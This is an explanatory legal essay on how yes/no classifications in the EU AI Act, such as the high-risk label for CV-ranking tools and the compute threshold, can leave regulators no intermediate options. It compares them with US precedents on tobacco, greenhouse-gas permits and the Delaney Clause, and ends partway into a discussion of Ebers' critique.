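# Threshold classifications in AI law and the loss of graduated regulatory responses

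## What is a threshold classification, and what can it foreclose?

A threshold classification is a yes/no legal test that determines which duties, powers or sanctions apply. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on such tests. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that EU legislators amended in July 2026, includes tests for whether a practice is on a list of banned ones, whether a system serves a high-risk use, and whether a developer trained a model with more than a set amount of computation. Companies can use these tests to work out in advance which rules apply to them. But the tests can also leave a regulator without intermediate options, because everything on the same side of the line gets the same treatment.

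For example, a simple CV-reading tool picks out job applicants' degrees and past employers and files them in a database that recruiters can search. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, regards this as a "narrow procedural task", which keeps the tool out of the high-risk class. If the company that makes the tool (the "provider") adds a function that scores each CV against the job description and shows the five best matches, the tool becomes high-risk, even if a recruiter may override every ranking. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) expl

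 that only the system's intended purpose counts, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose.

The provider of the filing tool must record, before selling it, why the tool poses no significant risk, and must register it in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the registration requirement but simplified it. The provider of the ranking tool has many more duties. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, instructions for the employers who use the tool, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties start on 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A third version, which applicants use to tailor their own CVs to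 a vacancy, falls outside the listed use, so its provider owes neither set of duties.

The examples come from draft guidance that will not be legally binding even in its final version. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, expected that version by the end of 2026.

The step from filing to ranking is a cliff, a point where a small change in the facts produces a large change in legal consequences. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, gives a starker example. In Arkansas, a person who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school may get ten extra years in prison. A person who sells at 1,001 feet gets no extra penalty, though they are hardly less culpable.

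That 1,000-foot limit is a bright line, a rule that anyone can apply without judgment. A standard uses a term such as "reasonable" or "unsafe", which officials and courts interpret case by case. Bright lines often rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk the law is meant to address, as distance from a school stands in for danger to children. A threshold classification can use either kind of test. The CV tool's classification depends largely on a standard, whether its output materially influences who gets hired.

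### Three triggers in AI law

A prohibited practice is a use or type of AI that Article 5 of the AI Act bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A practice that fits the description of a prohibited practice is banned unless an exception covers it.

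High-risk AI systems are legal, but they must meet a full set of requirements before sale or use. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI that is a safety component of a product regulated under product safety law, or is itself such a product, if an outside body must assess that product. The second is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including policing, education and employment. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only by a formal legal act.

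The third trigger applies to general-purpose models, on which developers build particular systems. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer uses to train a model. Above 10^25 FLOP, Article 51 creates a presumption that the model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", meaning one of the most capable, and its provider takes on extra duties. The presumption applies automatically, but the provider may rebut it. The law uses compute as a proxy for capability, which is much harder to measure.

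### Why the risk pyramid is only a rough guide

The Commission explains the Act with a pyramid of four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The pyramid conveys the general idea that stricter rules go with greater danger, but it is unreliable for working out what a given provider must do. Gil Gasiola's *Rebuilding the pyramid* replaces it with a decision diagram, a series of yes/no questions that ends in a class.

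The chain starts with the Article 5 list and its exceptions. The product-safety route comes next, and any system that meets its conditions is high-risk, with no exemption. A system caught by neither stage is checked against Annex III. If its use is not listed there, the system is minimal-risk and its provider has almost no mandatory duties. If its use is listed, the provider itself assesses whether the system poses a significant risk, subject to checks by the authorities.

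The CV filing tool leaves the high-risk class at this last question, but it does not drop to minimal risk, because its provider still has to document and register it. Gil Gasiola calls this level "non-high risk", and the official pyramid does not include it. He argues that the pyramid's "limited risk" tier consists of transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and is not a separate level, because these duties apply alongside whatever class a system is in. An interview bot that scores candidates is subject to both the high-risk and the transparency duties. The pyramid also omits the compute threshold, since the rules for general-purpose models apply in parallel to the classification of systems.

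Gil Gasiola's treatment of the exceptions to the bans is more open to dispute. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. He reads this exception as meaning that the danger is still excessive but the benefits outweigh it. The Act leaves unclear which class such a system then enters, so he would classify it as high-risk to prevent it from being treated as minimal risk. His proposal is meant to make the Act coherent, but it may matter less than he suggests, because his two main examples, emotion recognition and remote biometric identification, are both among the Annex III uses that the European Commission discusses in its draft guidelines. These systems would therefore normally be high-risk under Annex III anyway.

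### Graduated response and the enforcement pyramid

Regulation scholars had a different pyramid long before the AI Act. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) layers the measures an agency can take against a company by severity. Persuasion forms the wide base, because most enforcement happens there. If persuasion fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then brings a criminal prosecution, then suspends the company's licence or shuts the plant temporarily. At the tip, it revokes the licence permanently. Braithwaite's later *Responsive regulation* describes a presumption in favour of trying the lower layers first, while the agency shows everyone that it can escalate.

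This is the model of a graduated response, in which a regulator chooses among measures ranging from advice to withdrawal from the market, according to the risk or breach. Risk tiers are different. The Commission's pyramid sorts AI systems by use, mostly before anything has gone wrong, whereas the enforcement pyramid sorts measures, and the agency moves up or down it as the company resists or cooperates. A law could therefore have four risk tiers with only one measure available in each, or a single category with six.

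Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the middle layers are important because a drastic sanction is weak when it stands alone. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, and the stations know this, so its threats do little to deter them. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine five offences of rising seriousness, A to E, under a law with just two penalties, which suit C and D. Both penalties are harsher than the public will accept for A and B, so the agency can't acceptably punish those offences. Both are too mild for E, so a bold firm may profit from breaking the law. The remedy is to add at least three penalties, for A, B and E.

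The argument draws on game theory and on Braithwaite's observation of nursing-home inspections, and it has acknowledged limits. A firm that meets the regulator only once and cares only about profit will cheat if the regulator begins with persuasion. Irrational offenders may need a sanction that simply stops them, such as loss of a licence. The pyramid also concerns responses to bad conduct, while much of AI law imposes duties on companies that have done nothing wrong. For those duties, the counterpart of the pyramid's middle layer is a lighter or better-fitted set of requirements.

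### A binary trigger and a fixed consequence

People who complain about all-or-nothing laws often treat two questions as one. The first is whether the trigger is binary, so that a case either meets it or doesn't, or whether an official weighs matters of degree. The second is whether the consequence is fixed once the law applies. Kolber distinguishes how a threshold is worded from how the penalty relates to the conduct, and his speeding example yields all four combinations.

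| Trigger | Fixed consequence | Graded consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Binary: driving above 60 miles per hour | A flat fine of $100 | $10 for each mile per hour above 60 |
| A matter of degree: driving at an unsafe speed | A flat fine of $100 | A fine that rises with the danger |

With the binary trigger and the graded fine, a driver at 61 miles per hour pays $10 and a driver at 90 pays $300. The limit is sharp, but a driver who barely exceeds it pays little. If the trigger is instead a standard like "reasonable" speed and the fine stays flat, a police officer can consider the ice and the traffic but must still choose between $100 and nothing. A driver who was slightly too fast for the conditions then pays as much as a reckless one. Grading the consequence therefore restores the middle options, while replacing the number with a standard does not.

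A binary trigger forecloses little by itself; the loss comes from what legislators attach to each side of it. Suppose a law grades fines finely for driving above 60 miles an hour but imposes none below that speed. A driver who does 59 on an icy, crowded road escapes the rule completely, because the consequence below the line is fixed at zero. If the police can charge dangerous driving at any speed, that driver can still be punished, even though the line is just as sharp. Kolber accepts that some abrupt jumps in consequences may be worth having, because they make cases easier to decide, limit officials' discretion and give fair notice.

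### Over-response, gap and narrowing

Foreclosure, then, is the loss of intermediate measures because of the class into which a case falls. It takes three forms.

Over-response occurs within the category, where even marginal cases must receive the full consequence. As Gil Gasiola observes, AI systems at the same risk level all come under the same legal framework. A tool that ranks applicants for one post at a bakery carries the same high-risk label as a tool that screens all of a multinational's applicants. Whether that is excessive depends on how far the duties attached to the label can be adjusted to the case. If "risk management" can mean three pages for the bakery's tool and three hundred for the multinational's, the shared label causes little over-response.

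A gap lies on the other side of the line, where the regulator cannot act on a case at all, even one that falls just short of the threshold. Gil Gasiola believes the AI Act has such a gap. A system may turn out to be dangerous in its actual setting and still count as minimal-risk, because its use is on none of the Act's lists and the Act has no procedure for moving it to a higher risk category. He calls this "a significant loophole". The Act does lack that procedure, but this leaves a gap only if no other law covers the system and the regulator has no residual power to act on a dangerous product whatever its classification. Gasiola concedes that other laws may cover the system.

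Narrowing occurs when courts, officials or legislators shrink or postpone a category because its consequence is severe. Ayres and Braithwaite give examples from criminal justice. If the penalty for rape is death, juries that find this excessive will not convict, and if drunk driving means mandatory prison, many police officers will not make the arrest. The harsher law is then enforced less than a milder one would be.

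The Digital Omnibus shows some signs of narrowing the high-risk class. The European Parliament and Council tightened the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users or adds convenience, reasoning that the old wording risked making the class too broad. They also postponed the duties for Annex III systems by sixteen months, from August 2026. But they justified easing the rules by citing both a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and technical standards that were not ready, so the weight of the high-risk duties explains only part of the retreat. In the same regulation they also lengthened the list of banned practices, even though a ban is more severe than those duties.

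## How has an all-or-nothing consequence disabled regulators in other fields?

Three disputes from older American law show more clearly than the Digital Omnibus how a severe consequence affects regulators. In each, an agency wanted a moderate measure, the statute seemed to require a drastic one, and judges had to explain in writing whether the agency had a choice.

### Cigarettes

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over drugs and medical devices, and defines both broadly. A drug includes any article except food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and the definition of a device is similar. For decades the FDA held that cigarettes fell outside both definitions unless the maker advertised some health benefit. In 1996 it reversed that position and concluded that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a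 device for delivering it. Company documents had shown that manufacturers had long known how nicotine affects the body and wanted their products to have those effects.

The FDA wanted to keep cigarettes away from children, since 82% of adult smokers had their first cigarette before they were 18. It did not want to ban cigarettes. Its rule barred sales to anyone under 18, made shops check the photo ID of buyers under 27, ended free samples, and restricted advertising that young people were likely to see.

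Tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four, in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.*, that the FDA had no authority over ordinary tobacco products. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces together with the dissent, contains an argument that runs as follows:

1. Any drug or device that stays on the market must be safe for its intended use, meaning that its likely benefit to the user's health outweighs its risks.
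2. The FDA itself had found tobacco products unsafe, and blamed them for more than 400,000 deaths a year.
3. If tobacco products were devices, the Act would therefore oblige the FDA to remove them from the market.
4. Congress did not want a ban.
5. Tobacco products are therefore outside the FDA's authority.

Most of the legal argument concerns the third step, which O'Connor supports in two ways. First, the Act bans the sale of any "misbranded" device, meaning one that is dangerous to health when used as its label suggests, or whose label lacks directions adequate to protect users. Cigarettes would be misbranded because no directions could make smoking safe. Second, the Act requires the FDA to sort every device into one of three classes. Cigarettes would have to go into Class III, for devices that the ordinary controls cannot make reasonably safe. The FDA may approve a Class III device only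 on a showing of reasonable assurance that it is safe, and the agency had just documented at great length that cigarettes are unsafe.

O'Connor cites six statutes passed since 1965 for the fourth step. They require health warnings and ban broadcast advertising of tobacco, among other things, but Congress passed all of them on the assumption that cigarettes would remain on sale. If tobacco products cannot be used safely and cannot be banned, she concludes, "they simply do not fit".

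The FDA had tried to avoid having to ban cigarettes by comparing a ban with the alternatives. It argued that a sudden ban would put addicted smokers through severe withdrawal, might overwhelm the health services treating them, and would probably create a black market in cigarettes even more dangerous than the legal ones. It therefore concluded that keeping cigarettes on sale under restrictions was safer. The majority answered that safety under the Act depends on the product's effect on the person who uses it, not on harm caused by the agency's remedy.

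Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, disputes the inference that a finding of danger requires a ban. He notes that the majority's reasoning equally supports the opposite result, that the FDA has authority over cigarettes and must ban them. But his main argument is that the Act leaves the choice of remedy to the agency. Under the section on banned devices, the FDA "may" start proceedings against a device that poses an unreasonable risk. Other sections let it restrict sales, order a public notice, or require repair or refund. In his hypothetical, four people in a thousand die if smoking is unregulated, one dies if it is regulated, and two die if it is banned, because some smokers turn to the black market. A law that compels the ban would then cause twice as many deaths as regulation.

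Breyer's argument about the word "may" is stronger than the majority's. His argument about misbranding is weaker, because the Act flatly forbids the sale of misbranded products. He has to maintain that a cigarette is not "dangerous to health" once regulation has made it as harmless as possible, which strains the phrase. The majority's rule is also narrower than it first looks, since it requires a ban only when a product has no safe therapeutic use. O'Connor accepted that the FDA may regulate many dangerous products without banning them, including toxic cancer drugs, because for some patients the benefit exceeds the harm. She also pointed out that the FDA had repeatedly told Congress it lacked authority over tobacco, and that Congress had rejected bills that would have granted it. The Court might have reached the same result on that history alone.

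A drastic mandatory consequence can protect the companies it threatens, provided everyone knows that nobody will impose it. The tobacco industry used this tactic when it insisted that the law would require a ban on its own products. In *Tobacco Unregulated*, Gilhooley (2002), a former FDA lawyer, blames the agency's commissioner, David Kessler, for making the tactic easy. His rule dealt with youth smoking, but he claimed open-ended authority over nicotine. Gilhooley thinks the Supreme Court might have accepted a claim confined to the young. Her argument has some merit. Congress had itself pushed the states to outlaw sales to minors, so a mandatory ban limited to minors would have contradicted none of its policies. However, the majority reasoned from the danger of the product, and a cigarette is the same product whatever the buyer's age.

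The ruling left the warning labels and the broadcast advertising ban in place but struck down the FDA's entire rule. Congress took nine years to fill the gap. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco, according to Tobacco Control Laws' case summary, *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*. The Act made "tobacco product" a category separate from drugs and devices. The FDA can restrict sales and advertising, review new products before they reach the market, and set product standards, including lower nicotine levels, but it may not ban all cigarettes or cut nicotine to zero. When it sets a standard, it must consider the health of the whole population, including non-smokers, which is close to the test that the majority had refused to read into the older law. The classification is still binary, but the FDA can now choose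 among several responses to a product that falls within it.

### Greenhouse gases

The Clean Air Act sets its thresholds in numbers, whereas the food and drug law sets them in words. Anyone who builds a plant able to emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain types of plant, needs a construction permit. A separate programme requires an operating permit for plants able to emit 100 tons a year. To get a construction permit, the applicant must submit a detailed scientific analysis of the plant's effects and install the "best available control technology" for each regulated pollutant. The authority must hold a public hearing and decide within a year.

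For conventional pollutants these limits pick out large industrial plants. Carbon dioxide comes in far greater quantities, so the same limits would also catch office blocks, hotels and big shops. The problem became pressing after 2007, when the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Act's general definition. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went on to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and it believed that this step automatically brought the gases into the permit programmes as well. The Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014) gives the EPA's own projections of what would happen at the statutory limits:

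| | Before | With greenhouse gases at the statutory limits |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
| Sources needing an operating permit | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of administering those permits | $62 million | $21 billion |

The newly covered sources would also have faced permitting costs of $147 billion, and the EPA expected ten-year waits for construction permits to become common.

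The EPA's solution was the Tailoring Rule of 2010, which replaced the statutory limits with a much higher one for greenhouse gases. For the first six months of 2011, only plants that already needed a construction permit because of other pollutants had to control their greenhouse gases. From July 2011, a plant able to emit 100,000 tons a year needed a permit for its greenhouse gases alone. The agency said it might lower that figure later, but not below 50,000 tons.

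The Court struck down the new threshold. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency may interpret vague terms but may not replace a clear number with one it prefers. Requiring permits at the statutory numbers would be absurd, and the EPA could not change those numbers, so he concluded that "any air pollutant" in the permit triggers could not include greenhouse gases. He cited *Brown & Williamson*, where the Court had also reasoned that something fell outside a regulated category because including it would have intolerable consequences.

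The EPA could not have solved the problem by keeping the statutory limits and declining to enforce them against small sources. The Act lets private citizens sue, so a hotel that built without a permit would have risked a court order and penalties of up to $37,500 a day, whatever the agency's enforcement policy. The EPA had therefore tried to change the legal requirement itself.

Breyer dissented on this point too. He agreed that the Act needed an unwritten exception, but he would have read small greenhouse gas emitters out of "any source" in the definition, which covers "any source" that emits 250 tons of "any air pollutant". He argued that Congress chose 250 tons to spare small businesses and schools, whereas the majority's exception also spared large plants. Scalia replied that "air pollutant" has had several meanings in the Act, but 250 has only one. Breyer's exception serves the law's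 purpose better, but it would still have let the EPA replace 250 with a number 400 times as large, which a court would understandably resist. Because the number left no room for interpretation, the majority put the exception in the vaguer term "air pollutant", and it was much cruder than the one the EPA wanted.

The EPA lost less than the language of the ruling suggests. Seven justices agreed that if a plant needed a construction permit anyway, because of its conventional pollutants, the agency could still require it to use the best available control technology for greenhouse gases. According to the government's lawyer, these "anyway" sources produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from American stationary sources. The additional plants that the EPA had tried to cover produced about 3%.

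The Supreme Court left this authority in place for two reasons. The wording was clearer, because the Act demands control technology for "each pollutant subject to regulation". The consequence was also adjustable, because officials choose the technology case by case, take its cost into account, and cannot use it to order a fundamental redesign of the plant. The Court itself therefore fixed the problem in its judgment, by removing the gases from one part of the law but keeping them in the part where officials could fit the burden to the plant.

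### Carcinogens in food

In both of those cases judges shrank the category. With the Delaney Clause, they enforced the consequence.

Congress passed the Delaney Clause in 1958, in a law on food additives. If appropriate tests show that an additive causes cancer in people or animals, no regulator may treat it as safe, at any dose and whatever its benefits. Scientists had told Congress that they could not determine a safe level for carcinogens, so a flat ban looked like the only safe rule. Representative James Delaney was also angry that the FDA had permitted small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food, and he said that door "should be slammed shut and locked".

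In 1977, the FDA moved to ban the artificial sweetener saccharin because it believed the Delaney Clause left no room to set a safe level or weigh benefits, according to Breyer's dissent in the tobacco case, available on FindLaw. Congress passed a law postponing the ban and kept extending the delay, so the ban never took effect. Congress had left a strict rule in place but put off applying it, as EU legislators later did with the duties for high-risk AI systems.

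Pesticides raised a more complicated problem. A separate part of the law let regulators weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks and set maximum residue levels, called "tolerances", for raw crops, even if the pesticide caused cancer. Processed food could contain the residue as long as its concentration stayed within the raw-crop tolerance. But processing can concentrate a residue, as when producers dry grapes into raisins or press cottonseed for oil. Above the tolerance, the residue became a food additive, and the Delaney Clause banned it if it caused cancer, however slight the excess or small the danger.

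In 1988 the EPA announced that four pesticides it had approved for processed foods caused cancer. It kept the approvals anyway because it considered the risk "de minimis", or too small to matter. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the EPA generally used the term to mean an added lifetime risk of at most one in a million. The EPA also cited a 1987 National Academy of Sciences study, which suggested that whether a pesticide concentrates during processing may have little to do with its actual cancer risk. If so, strict enforcement could ban one pesticide while leaving a more dangerous one legal because it did not concentrate.

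The Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) rejected the exception, holding that the EPA has no discretion once it finds that an additive causes cancer. The judges acknowledged that the EPA's approach might be more enlightened than the one Congress had chosen, but said that only Congress could change the law. The Supreme Court later read an exception for tobacco into a different statute, likely because the two courts had different views of what Congress wanted. Congress had shown for decades that it wanted cigarettes on sale, whereas the record from 1958 showed that it had chosen the rigidity of the Delaney Clause on purpose.

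The clause let scientists judge whether a substance causes cancer, and removed their discretion only after they had decided. Some of its severity in practice came from the EPA's "coordination policy". Under that policy, the GAO explains, a pesticide that could not get a tolerance for processed food also lost its tolerance for the raw crop, so a problem with raisins could end a pesticide's use on grapes. After the ruling the EPA proposed to revoke the processed-food approvals, but it had still not withdrawn the raw-crop tolerances when the GAO reported. Because the EPA had written the policy, it could undo this part of the all-or-nothing effect itself.

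In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which cleared the House by 417 votes to none. The Act removed all pesticide residues from the definition of a food additive, so the Delaney Clause no longer applied to them. In exchange, it set a single safety standard for raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", which a congressional report interpreted as at most one extra cancer per million lifetimes. It also added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children. Cross (1997), in *The Consequences of Consensus*, calls the new standard perhaps the most significant part of the law but considers some of the law's compromises dangerous. The EPA could now set a permitted level for a carcinogenic residue instead of choosing between approval and a ban.

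Newspapers wrongly reported the end of the Delaney Clause. It remained in force for other food additives, colourings and animal drugs, and a companion bill to soften it there died without a committee vote. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, argues that critics had misdescribed the clause from the start, since it had always allowed carcinogenic residues within the raw-crop tolerance. He is right, and the old law was therefore less absolute than its reputation. But the EPA had no middle option for residues that concentrated above that tolerance.

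Turner's more basic objection is that Delaney's supporters saw the regulators' loss of discretion as the benefit of the clause. They wanted Congress, not the regulators, to decide what risk was acceptable. They doubted that anyone could measure a one-in-a-million risk reliably, and some consumer groups feared that the reform would keep in use 35 pesticides that regulators were about to outlaw.

### Do strict standards mean fewer standards?

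Severity may also deter regulation before any case reaches a court. An agency that knows it would have to regulate a substance very strictly may put off regulating it at all. Mendeloff made this argument about toxic chemicals in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981) and developed it further in a book, *The dilemma of toxic substance regulation* (1988). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took it up in 1990 as one of his "paradoxes of the regulatory state".

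Mendeloff's main example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American workers. Its standards for arsenic and benzene cost around $20 million for each cancer death they prevented, according to estimates he cites, while the figure for its asbestos standard was less than $200,000. Each further cut in exposure usually costs more than the last. Mendeloff therefore compares an agency that issues one standard a year, cutting exposure by 95%, with one that issues five standards a year, each cutting exposure by 50%. The second would very probably prevent deaths more cheaply.

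He proposes several ways strictness might reduce the number of standards. A very strict rule needs more evidence to survive court and White House review, so it takes more staff and time. Industry is also more likely to challenge it. The only major OSHA standard that industry did not challenge in court, a 1977 limit on the chemical acrylonitrile, was less strict than was technically feasible. And politicians who tolerate a few very expensive rules might not tolerate a hundred.

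The records of OSHA and the EPA fit the theory. By 1981 OSHA had regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding that set no exposure limits. It had not acted on more than 30 new or tighter limits recommended by the government's own research institute. The EPA had regulated even fewer hazardous air pollutants, just four, and 36 others were under study with no rule expected. The Clean Air Act required it to protect health with "an ample margin of safety" regardless of cost, which for a carcinogen might mean allowing no exposure. The EPA waited almost three years to regulate vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastics, after learning that it caused cancer in humans. The agency was reluctant either to defy the statute or to shut down the industry.

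But Mendeloff himself lists other causes of the backlog, including start-up problems, a shortage of good staff and the temptation to wait for better information. He concedes that the evidence for his historical claim is much weaker than the logic behind it. *OSHA*, a chapter in a political history of workplace regulation, gives a rival account in which the law made workers' protection depend on enforcement, which in turn depended on the short-term calculations of elected politicians. If that was the main cause, making standards milder would not have led to many more of them. In *Not so paradoxical*, Shapiro and McGarity (1991) disagreed with Sunstein and set out a rationale for technology-based regulation, which ties a firm's duties to what available equipment can achieve.

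Even for vinyl chloride, a strict standard did not always take long. OSHA imposed strict workplace limits in 1974, two years before the EPA's air standard. One difference is that OSHA had to consider what was feasible, while the EPA's statute, read literally, might have forced the factories to close. The two cases suggest a narrower thesis than Mendeloff's, that agencies hesitate when a statute sets no limit on how strict they must be. Two decisions on one chemical can't prove this, but it fits the court cases better than a general claim about strictness.

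### The conditions the cases share

In all three court cases, the judges read the statute as attaching a severe consequence to the category and leaving the agency no milder measure within it. Each agency thought that consequence was wrong for at least some of what the category covered: a ban on cigarettes would do harm, a permit for every large hotel was pointless, and the pesticide risk was tiny. Outsiders could also sue the agency, so it could not quietly apply the law more gently. Mendeloff's agencies faced the first two conditions, but they had more control over when to start making a rule, and where severity held them back, the result was delay.

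How much each agency lost depended on what other powers it had. The EPA could still regulate the plants responsible for most of the greenhouse gas emissions at issue, because those plants needed permits regardless of their greenhouse gas emissions. The FDA had no comparable power over cigarettes until Congress granted it one.

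## Does the European Union's high-risk label leave room for tailored duties?

A high-risk AI system may stay on the EU market as long as its provider meets a set of duties. The high-risk label is therefore milder than the choice the FDA seemed to face in 1996 between banning cigarettes and leaving them alone. Critics still call the label all-or-nothing, because a provider owes either the whole set of duties or almost none of it. Whether they are right depends on how far the duties can be adjusted for different high-risk systems, and on what officials can do about a dangerous system that isn't classified as high-risk.

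### Two versions of one tool

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on Article 6 of the AI Act, which sets the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026, so it may still revise its interpretation.

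Classification starts from the system's intended purpose, the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the European Commission will treat those high-risk uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the sales material contradicts it. The maker of the CV filing tool could therefore probably make it high-risk just by advertising that it finds the best candidates.

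If the provider describes each tool accurately, the filing tool and the ranking tool take these paths through Article 6:

| Step | Tool that files CVs | Tool that ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Product route, Article 6(1) | Not a regulated product | Not a regulated product |
| Annex III list, Article 6(2) | Listed, as recruitment | Listed, as recruitment |
| Four exceptions, Article 6(3) | Procedural or preparatory task | None fits |
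| Profiling | No, if it only sorts facts | Yes, it evaluates people |
| Result | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it | High-risk, with the full set of duties |

### The product route

The product route applies only to products that need an outside assessment and fall under a safety law listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. Recruitment software meets neither condition.

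Safety components are harder to classify. A component can qualify because its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or because its failure would create danger. The European Commission illustrates the second test with AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Although efficiency is not a safety function, the AI is a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a high bill.

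The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed this route, though less than its wording suggests. It no longer counts convenience and performance tools as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety, so the gas optimiser is still covered. Read literally, it may exclude an efficiency tool that could wreck a machine without hurting anyone, because the general definition includes danger to property but the clause that brings performance tools back in covers only health and safety. The Omnibus also excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

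### The list and its exceptions

Both CV tools fall under the employment heading of Annex III, which covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission reads this broadly to include tools that appreciably influence the hiring decision, for instance by drawing up a shortlist, even if they don't determine who gets the job. Targeted job advertisements also count because they affect who hears about a vacancy. But an assistant that explains company policy to new staff doesn't count as recruitment, because they have already been hired, and neither does general advertising for an employer that isn't tied to a vacancy.

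A provider whose tool is on the list can still avoid the label if the tool meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3):

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking a lawyer's membership number against the bar's register.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a completed text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as signs of bias in anonymised hiring records, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
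- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The filing tool qualifies for an exception to the high-risk label. The Commission describes the tool's work as a narrow procedural task but cites the exception for preparatory tasks, which looks like a drafting error. The error makes little difference, because a tool needs to fit only one exception, and a procedural task done before the assessment can fit both.

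The ranking tool fits none of the exemptions. Scoring an applicant involves a value judgment, so it is not merely procedural. The tool gives the recruiter a specific evaluation of a person, which is more than preparation. It does so before the recruiter has decided anything, so there is no finished human work for it to improve or audit.

In the Commission's view, the four conditions for exemption are exhaustive, and there is no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk. A provider therefore cannot qualify for an exemption by showing in some other way that its tool is safe, such as with five years of test results showing no harm from a ranking tool. A system that meets one of the conditions, however, may be exempt even though some risk remains. The exceptions thus depend mostly on what task the software performs, rather than on an assessment of its risk. The Commission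 wants them read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

The Commission's position that a recruiter's review does not change the tool's class follows from this. Human involvement matters only as evidence that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that it improves finished work. The rule is strict but sensible, because nearly every provider would promise human review if that were enough to avoid the label. In its example of a tool that runs background checks on applicants, the Commission also points out that an employer may push "high risk" candidates down the pile before anyone opens their files.

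The line between filing and evaluating CVs is not always clear. A CV database that recruiters can search is exempt. A tool that searches social media and the agency's own CVs for people who meet a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience and technical skills, is high-risk because it produces a shortlist. But a recruiter who types the same criteria into the exempt database also gets a list of matching people. The Commission would presumably say that the high-risk tool selects candidates, while the database only retrieves records. Providers may find that distinction hard to apply when deciding how sophisticated to make a database's search function.

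### Profiling

Even a tool that fits an exception is high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling, a term from data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Predicting how well people will do a job is profiling, but sorting them by age or height may not be.

The ranking tool would therefore be high-risk even if its provider found an exception. In a less obvious example from the European Commission, an employer uses AI during recruitment to spot hiring decisions that depart from its usual pattern, which could fit the third exception. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, so the system is high-risk even though it profiles recruiters rather than applicants. Many of the uses in Annex III consist of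 evaluating people, so the profiling rule probably rules out the exceptions for a large share of the tools on the list.

Providers cannot avoid the label by splitting a product into modules that would not be high-risk on their own. If several modules together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system, including when they are AI agents that pass work to each other. A filing module that feeds a ranking module loses its exemption unless it is genuinely separable and its output does not shape the assessment.

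### Documenting an exemption

Providers can claim an exemption without advance approval. The provider of the filing tool records the tool's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exception applies and why, and why the tool does not profile anyone. The provider must be ready to show this record to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

The provider must also enter the tool in the public EU database. The European Parliament and Council simplified that entry by removing the summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the tool is on sale. They justified the change as more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. However, it makes outside scrutiny harder, because a rival, journalist or trade union can see which exception the provider relies on but no longer why. Officials can still ask for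 the full reasoning.

### The all-or-nothing charge

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Martin Ebers favours regulating AI by risk but argues that important parts of the Act do not really do so. One of his objections is that the Act sorts systems into closed categories fixed in advance, even though a system's danger depends on the particular case. Another is that the Act considers risks without weighing them against benefits.

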